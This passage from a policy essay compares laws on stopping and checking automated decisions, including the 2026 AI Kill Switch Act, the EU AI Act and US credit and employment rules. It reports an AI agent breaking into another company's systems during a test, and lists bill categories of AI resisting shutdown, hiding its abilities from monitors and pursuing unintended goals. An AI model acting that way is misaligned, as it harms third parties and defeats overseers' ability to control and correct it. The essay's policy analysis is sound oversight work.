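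Drills on the live system cost money and can cause the disruption they are meant to prevent. A lender can limit both by halting one small product for ten minutes at a quiet time. If an organisation considers even that too dangerous, it has learned that it can't safely use its switch in an emergency.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would amend homeland security law to make some companies maintain such a switch. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

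The bill covers an AI system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company that offers it to others must also have earned, together with its affiliates, at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions by regulation within 90 days of the bill becoming law and then every year.

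Companies that meet both tests would have to be able to stop a model's output, cut off particular users, and shut the system down. They would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which means one of the following outside structured testing:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
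- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response to such an incident after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The department would also have to consider rules for graduated steps, such as slowing a system down, disabling one ability, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order.

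In late November 2026 the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to a leadership post, wanted Congress to pass it before new members took their seats in January.

The bill targets catastrophic harm from the largest models and would do very little about wrong decisions in hiring or credit. The lender's scoring model falls far below both thresholds. Even if the bill covered that model, it would take about 67,000 wrong refusals, each costing an applicant $1,500, to reach $100 million. At four a minute, that would take 28 ten-hour days. The bill would affect employers and lenders mainly as customers, if the government shut down a large model that their software ran on.

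Supporters of the bill argue that no law currently guarantees that developers can stop their most powerful systems. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which backs the bill, also argues that developers with reliable controls will win customers and release products faster.

One objection is that the bill may not cover the incident that prompted it. Lieu's office presents the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face breach, but Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began in an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill excludes both incidents in structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others. The agent arguably left the test when it entered another company's systems, but the model would still be excluded because it was unreleased.

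In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that proposals for AI kill switches leave it unclear who triggers the stop, what it shuts off and when it is justified. The House bill is fairly clear about who triggers the stop, since it names the Secretary, but much less clear about when a stop is justified. Read literally, a "loss-of-control scenario" could include a recruiting agent that pursues the wrong aim with a single applicant, and only the requirement that the response be proportionate would keep it small.

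The bill also gives limited protection to people who depend on a system that the government stops. The department would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing its rules, and the company would have to notify users as far as practicable. But the bill doesn't require a hospital, employer or benefits office to have a fallback, and the department could take five days to answer a request for reconsideration. Because the reporting deadline would be 15 days, the government would usually learn of a fast-moving fault too late to stop it, so the company running the system would still have to make the first decision about whether to shut it down.

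## What the law requires and whether it should require more

Lenders and employers already have legal duties covering some of the four controls, mostly records, explanations and human review. Of the laws compared below, only the rules for automated trading require software to check each action before it takes effect.

### The laws compared by control

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on AI, and its most detailed duties apply to "high-risk" uses. EU and UK data protection law also covers fully automated decisions about people. In the United States, Regulation B sets federal rules for lenders on credit refusals, and states such as Colorado and California have added their own laws.

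| Law | Check before each decision takes effect | Records | Human review | Means of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses (from 2 December 2027) | No automated check | Automatic logs, kept at least six months | Trained staff who can override the system | "Stop" button or similar |
| EU and UK data protection law | None | No set log of each decision | On request, after a fully automated decision | None |
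| Colorado SB 26-189 (due from 1 January 2027) | None | Three years | On request, if "commercially reasonable" | None |
| California privacy rules (from 1 January 2027) | None | Risk assessment of the system | Opt-out, or appeal to a person | None |
| California employment discrimination rules (since October 2025) | None | Four years | None | None |
| California SB 947, firing and discipline (from 1 July 2027) | A person must corroborate the software's output | Description of the worker's data, on request | Required before the employer acts | None |
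| US Regulation B, credit | None | 25 months | None | None |
| EU algorithmic trading rules (since 2018) | Automatic limits on price, size and number of messages | Five years | Approval to release a blocked order | Kill function |

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for decisions about people. A job candidate might learn in October that software had confused two people's files in March. By then the employer could have deleted the logs, unless another law required it to keep them. Regulation B's 25-month retention period only just covers the roughly 24 months a loan takes to show its full outcome.

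### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A lender that builds its own scoring model is both provider and deployer.

The provider must identify and reduce risks, and test the system before release against measures and thresholds set in advance, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The system must also be able to log events automatically. The Act lists the minimum contents of the log for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, but for loans and hiring it sets only general purposes, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system. A lender's log could arguably meet those purposes and still omit the timed-out income check that explained the wrong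 refusals in the earlier example.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee an AI system be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it "in a safe state". They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is weak protection, though, since even people who rated biased hiring advice as poor tended to follow it.

The European Commission's *Article 26* gives deployers duties of their own. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system, and tell people they are subject to it. They must suspend the system if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial law, and they keep their logs with the other documents that law requires.

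Under these rules, the lender would have needed a way to stop its system when staff recognised the monthly-income fault at 11:40. Its duty to use it would have depended on whether wrong refusals counted as a risk to fundamental rights. Neither article would have required the lender to compare two income figures, a check that could have held back the refusals from 11:00.

### Which uses count as high-risk

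An annex to the Act lists eight areas, including employment and essential services, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*. Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces the wording on services, which covers decisions on public benefits, credit scoring except in fraud detection, and the pricing of life and health insurance.

The list leaves out many consequential decisions. It omits car insurance, so the Act's high-risk duties would not apply to the insurance quote that a fault doubled from $900 to $1,800. According to the European Commission's *Essential Services*, the list covers a credit agency's score when a landlord uses it to choose tenants, but not software that values a house as security for a loan or software that only checks whether a health insurance claim is valid under the policy.

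Leaving health insurance claims off the list is hard to justify by the size of the harm, because refusing to pay for surgery can hurt a patient more than charging a higher premium. The Commission reasons that checking a claim differs from assessing risk or setting a price, which the list names. The list does cover similar software when a public authority uses it to screen applications for healthcare benefits.

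### The move to December 2027

The high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the annex, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records the amendment's adoption on 16 June. The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) gives three reasons for the delay: the technical standards that companies would use to comply were late, some countries had not yet set up the responsible authorities, and keeping the original date risked a large increase in costs.

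According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system on the market before the new date has to meet the high-risk requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. A lender that introduces a scoring model in November 2027 could use it for years without meeting them, as long as no one substantially modifies it. That gives the lender a reason to postpone improvements. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if they are not modified.

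### What a refused applicant can demand

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may make them only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The person can usually demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the restriction for decisions that do not rely on sensitive data such as health records, but kept similar rights to be informed, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

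The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. In 2025 the EU's highest court applied this right to a case in which a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the explanation must show how the customer's own data led to the result, and that a formula alone is not enough. One way to meet this requirement is to describe how different data would have changed the result. An organisation that keeps only the final score could not give such an explanation.

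In the United States, Regulation B generally requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A lender that refuses must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, and the reasons must accurately describe the factors it considered. The regulation gives the applicant no right to have a person reconsider the refusal. Someone who spots an error in a credit report can dispute it with the credit bureau, but the lender doesn't have to hold the loan while the bureau investigates.

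### Disparate impact in US credit law

Federal credit rules used to cover some harms that can't be seen in any single refusal of credit. Under disparate impact, a neutral rule can be illegal if it disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. Regulation B had included this "effects test" since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

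A Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate-impact claims. The bureau had already stopped using the doctrine in supervision and enforcement and was looking instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

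NCLC argues that the change contradicts 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators, and links it to a 2025 executive order against disparate-impact rules across government. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading. A 2015 Supreme Court ruling still allows disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages.

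### What Colorado kept and dropped

Colorado passed the first broad US state law on high-risk AI in 2024. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, by Levi and Ghaemmaghami, describes what followed. Industry critics called the law unworkable and especially burdensome for small companies. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the federal government moved to join the case, its first such step against a state AI law. According to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026), a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April. The state repealed the act in May, before it took effect.

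The replacement, SB 26-189, drops the annual impact assessments, the risk management programme and the duty of care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. These were the parts that would have required an organisation to look for faults before anyone complained.

The Colorado General Assembly kept duties that apply mainly around the time of the decision and after it. The organisation must post a notice that it uses such software. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, it must describe the decision in plain language, explain the software's role, and tell the person how to correct wrong data and ask for human review. It must keep records for three years, but only those "reasonably necessary" to show that it complied. These records "may include" the software's version, and the law doesn't require a log of each decision.

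The 2024 act already offered an appeal with human review where technically feasible, although Levi and Ghaemmaghami describe the right to human review as new. The new law improves on the act by defining meaningful review. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, consider the available primary evidence, and "not default to the system output". None of the 41 policies in Green's study of human oversight defined the term. The new law's definition still doesn't require anyone to measure whether reviewers catch errors.

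Enforcement may be limited. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and an organisation usually gets 60 days to fix a correctable violation before any action. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for this work in the first fiscal year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra employee. xAI's lawsuit could still delay the start date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

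### California's three sets of rules

California's privacy regulator has rules for software that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in significant decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and loans. From January 2027 businesses must tell people about the software, explain its results on request and generally let them opt out. A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a person who can reverse the decision. The state's privacy act exempts much of the data that lenders hold, so the rules matter more for employers. Separate civil rights regulations apply discrimination law to employers' automated tools and require employers to keep records for four years.

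The newest law, SB 947, covers only firing and discipline. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* (2026). CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains how it works. An employer may not fire or discipline anyone based on software output alone. An employer that relies primarily on that output must have a person corroborate it with the underlying data or with other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If the person can't corroborate the output, the employer may not use it. A violation may bring a civil penalty of $500, and the state's Labor Commissioner can also seek remedies such as reinstatement.

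Much depends on the word "primarily", because an employer could say that it gave the software's score less weight than a manager's opinion. Employers in New York City can similarly decide for themselves whether their hiring software falls under the audit law.

A broader bill that also covered hiring, pay and promotion had failed a year earlier. Cardman (2025), in *California Passes a Bunch of New Employment Laws*, quotes Newsom's objection that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even harmless tools. The narrower version leaves out job applicants, who may have as much to lose as employees and have less chance of finding out what the software did.

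### Whether any of these laws requires a pre-action check

The table supports the view that AI laws mostly require records and review, but there are partial exceptions. Under the AI Act, a deployer may not act on a remote biometric identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, except in some policing and border cases. SB 947 requires one person's confirmation in some firings. Both checks happen before the decision takes effect, but they rely on people, not software.

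The AI Act comes closest to describing an automated gate in a recital, an explanatory passage that does not create duties. The recital, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, recommends "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself" where appropriate. A hard block fits that description. The Act's binding text requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. A regulator could argue that a lender with no test for conflicting income figures had failed this requirement. But the Act leaves the method open, so the lender could reply that it had chosen other measures.

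Regulation B has a similar indirect effect. To give accurate reasons for a refusal, a lender has to work them out for that applicant, so it has an incentive to test them before sending the refusal letter. But the rule penalises a false reason only after the applicant has received it.

### What trading rules demand

The EU's algorithmic trading rules are much more specific. A firm's software must automatically block or cancel orders priced outside set limits, stop orders that are unusually large in value or volume, and limit how many messages it sends to the market. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must switch itself off and stay off until a designated person turns it back on. Real-time alerts must appear within five seconds. A firm may release a blocked order only in exceptional cases, after its risk management staff have verified the order and a designated person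 has authorised it.

Firms choose most of the limits themselves, as brokers do under the American market access rule. That lets the rules cover very different businesses, but it also lets firms set weak limits. Citigroup's London desk was subject to the British version of these rules in May 2022, but its limits still let through much of the mistaken $444 billion basket.

### The case for checking every decision

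Legislators who want more control over automated decisions have mostly asked for a person to be involved. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, presents SB 947 in those terms. Support for automated checks on every action comes mainly from engineers who design gates for AI agents, such as Bhadane and colleagues and Oswal and Cadeddu. Several of these engineers work for companies that sell such gates, which is a reason for caution, but their argument can be judged separately.

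The first argument for requiring more is that a fault in an AI system can harm hundreds of people before anyone could ask for a review. Laws that rely on complaints also help few of those people, and Colorado's law doesn't require a lender to look for the others.

Remedies after the event are also slow. If the lender wrongly refuses a Colorado applicant on 9 March, it has until 8 April to explain the decision and tell the applicant about the right to a review. The statute sets no deadline for the review itself, so the correction may come too late to help.

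Defenders of the present approach can answer that good records allow an organisation to correct a whole batch of mistakes without waiting for complaints. A lender that did so by the next morning would prevent much of the harm. Later correction works for decisions that can wait a day, but it does not help a patient whose insurer has refused urgent treatment.

The trading rules show that a legal duty of this kind is practical. Regulators imposed it on trading firms, which make decisions far faster than any lender, without first determining the right limit for every firm.

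### Costs, empty compliance and wrongly blocked applicants

The most common objection is cost. Industry critics raised it against Colorado's 2024 act, and EU legislators gave it as a reason for their delay. In 2010 the SEC estimated that pre-trade controls would cost the average broker $47,300 a year to run. At that price, the lender with 2.5 million decisions a year would pay about two cents per decision. An employer that receives 200 applications a year would pay about $237 per application, which could be more than the software costs.

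A law could reduce this burden by requiring software suppliers to build in the checks, so that thousands of small customers share the cost. It could also exempt organisations that make few decisions, since staff who handle 200 applications a year can read them all. But if the law counted each customer's decisions separately, a fault in a product that 5,000 small employers use would go unchecked, so the supplier's duty should depend on the total number of decisions its customers make with the product.

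A second worry is that organisations would install checks that satisfy an auditor without stopping any bad decisions. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that teams already point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. Before Knight Capital lost more than $460 million, its compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the market access rule. Green's argument about human oversight applies here too, because a certificate stating that software checks every decision could make a bad system easier to defend.

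The best approach is to regulate how well the checks work instead of what equipment a company installs. For example, a regulator could send a lender test applications with planted faults and require it to report how many faults its checks caught and how many false alarms they raised. The regulator should choose the faults, because a lender would tend to choose those it could already detect. These tests would still miss faults that nobody had thought of.

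A duty to check could also harm the people it is meant to protect. In the earlier example, a lender that lost $980 from each faulty decision and $20 from each unnecessary delay should hold a decision if the chance of a fault was above 2%. Suppose a law added a fine of $20,000, the maximum for a violation in Colorado, for every faulty decision the lender let through. The threshold would fall to

20 / (20 + 980 + 20,000) ≈ 0.1%.

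The lender would then hold any decision that was less than 99.9% likely to be sound. Applicants with unusual histories or little credit data would wait longest. Lawmakers could limit these waits by setting a deadline for resolving each held case and by making unreasonable delay a violation too. Without such a deadline, a strict duty would probably replace some wrong refusals with long waits.

### Harms a check cannot see

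A check on each decision would miss discrimination and price coordination that appear only across many decisions. A law can require group-level monitoring as well, so this gap alone is no reason to reject checks. But organisations have limited compliance budgets, and spending on checks might leave less for monitoring. A lender might also present its checks as evidence that its decisions are fair. Colorado's law is a useful model because complying with it is no defence to violating any other law.

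The trading precedent is also weaker than it seems, because a lender has nothing like a customer's instructions to compare a refusal with. If a law required lenders to block "erroneous" refusals, nobody could reliably identify which ones to block.

The analogy does hold for malfunctions, such as missing data or two sources that disagree, which a lender can detect without knowing whether the applicant would repay. A duty to check only for malfunctions would be much easier to enforce than a duty to make sound decisions, though it would leave errors of judgement to other laws.

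### Sampling, outcome duties and liability

Checking a sample takes less work than checking every decision. If two reviewers examined 150 of the day's 10,000 decisions at random, they would have about a 91% chance of seeing at least one of the 160 wrong refusals that the monthly-income fault caused. For a fault that affected one decision in 1,000, the chance would be about 14%. Sampling can find common faults, though usually too late to prevent the first harm. It works best as a test of whether other controls are missing faults.

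Outcome duties make an organisation responsible for results and let it choose how to achieve them. Disparate-impact law is the main example, and NCLC wants it to keep applying to credit. Colorado's repealed duty of care was another. According to Levi and Ghaemmaghami, the Trump administration opposes such duties, arguing that they force companies to take race and sex into account and make American AI less competitive. Outcome duties can reach group-level harms that individual checks miss. But they are slow (the employer in the earlier example needed about 17 weeks of data to detect a gap), and they do little for a person whose file contains a stranger's debts.

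Liability relies on lawsuits to make organisations pay for harm. Colorado's law divides fault for discrimination between the software's developer and its user, and it cancels contract terms that shift one's share to the other. That gives both a reason to prevent discrimination. But someone who has lost $1,500 in extra interest is unlikely to hire a lawyer. If one in ten of the 160 applicants recovered that amount, the lender would pay $24,000 for $240,000 of harm. A standard remedy in economics is to divide damages by the chance of having to pay them. Here that would multiply damages by ten, so the lender would bear the full cost. Courts would struggle to estimate that chance, and applicants who never learned of the mistake would still receive nothing.

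### Scaling the duty to what can be undone

Requiring automated checks only where a mistake is hard to reverse best balances their benefits against their burdens. Bhadane and colleagues' gate is likewise stricter about such actions. The AI Act moves in this direction by requiring oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". SB 947 does too by singling out the loss of a job, although rejecting an applicant can be just as final once the employer has hired someone else.

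A legal duty to run pre-action checks could cover organisations and suppliers whose software makes many decisions. The software would have to test for malfunctions before any action that is hard to undo, and hold the case if it found one. Legislators would need to decide which actions qualify, and the answer can change with time. For example, rejecting a job applicant becomes harder to undo once the employer fills the post.

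The law would also have to specify what happens when the check breaks down. In the lender's record of 9 March, the income comparison timed out and the gate sent the refusal anyway, so a duty only to install that check would not have helped the applicant.
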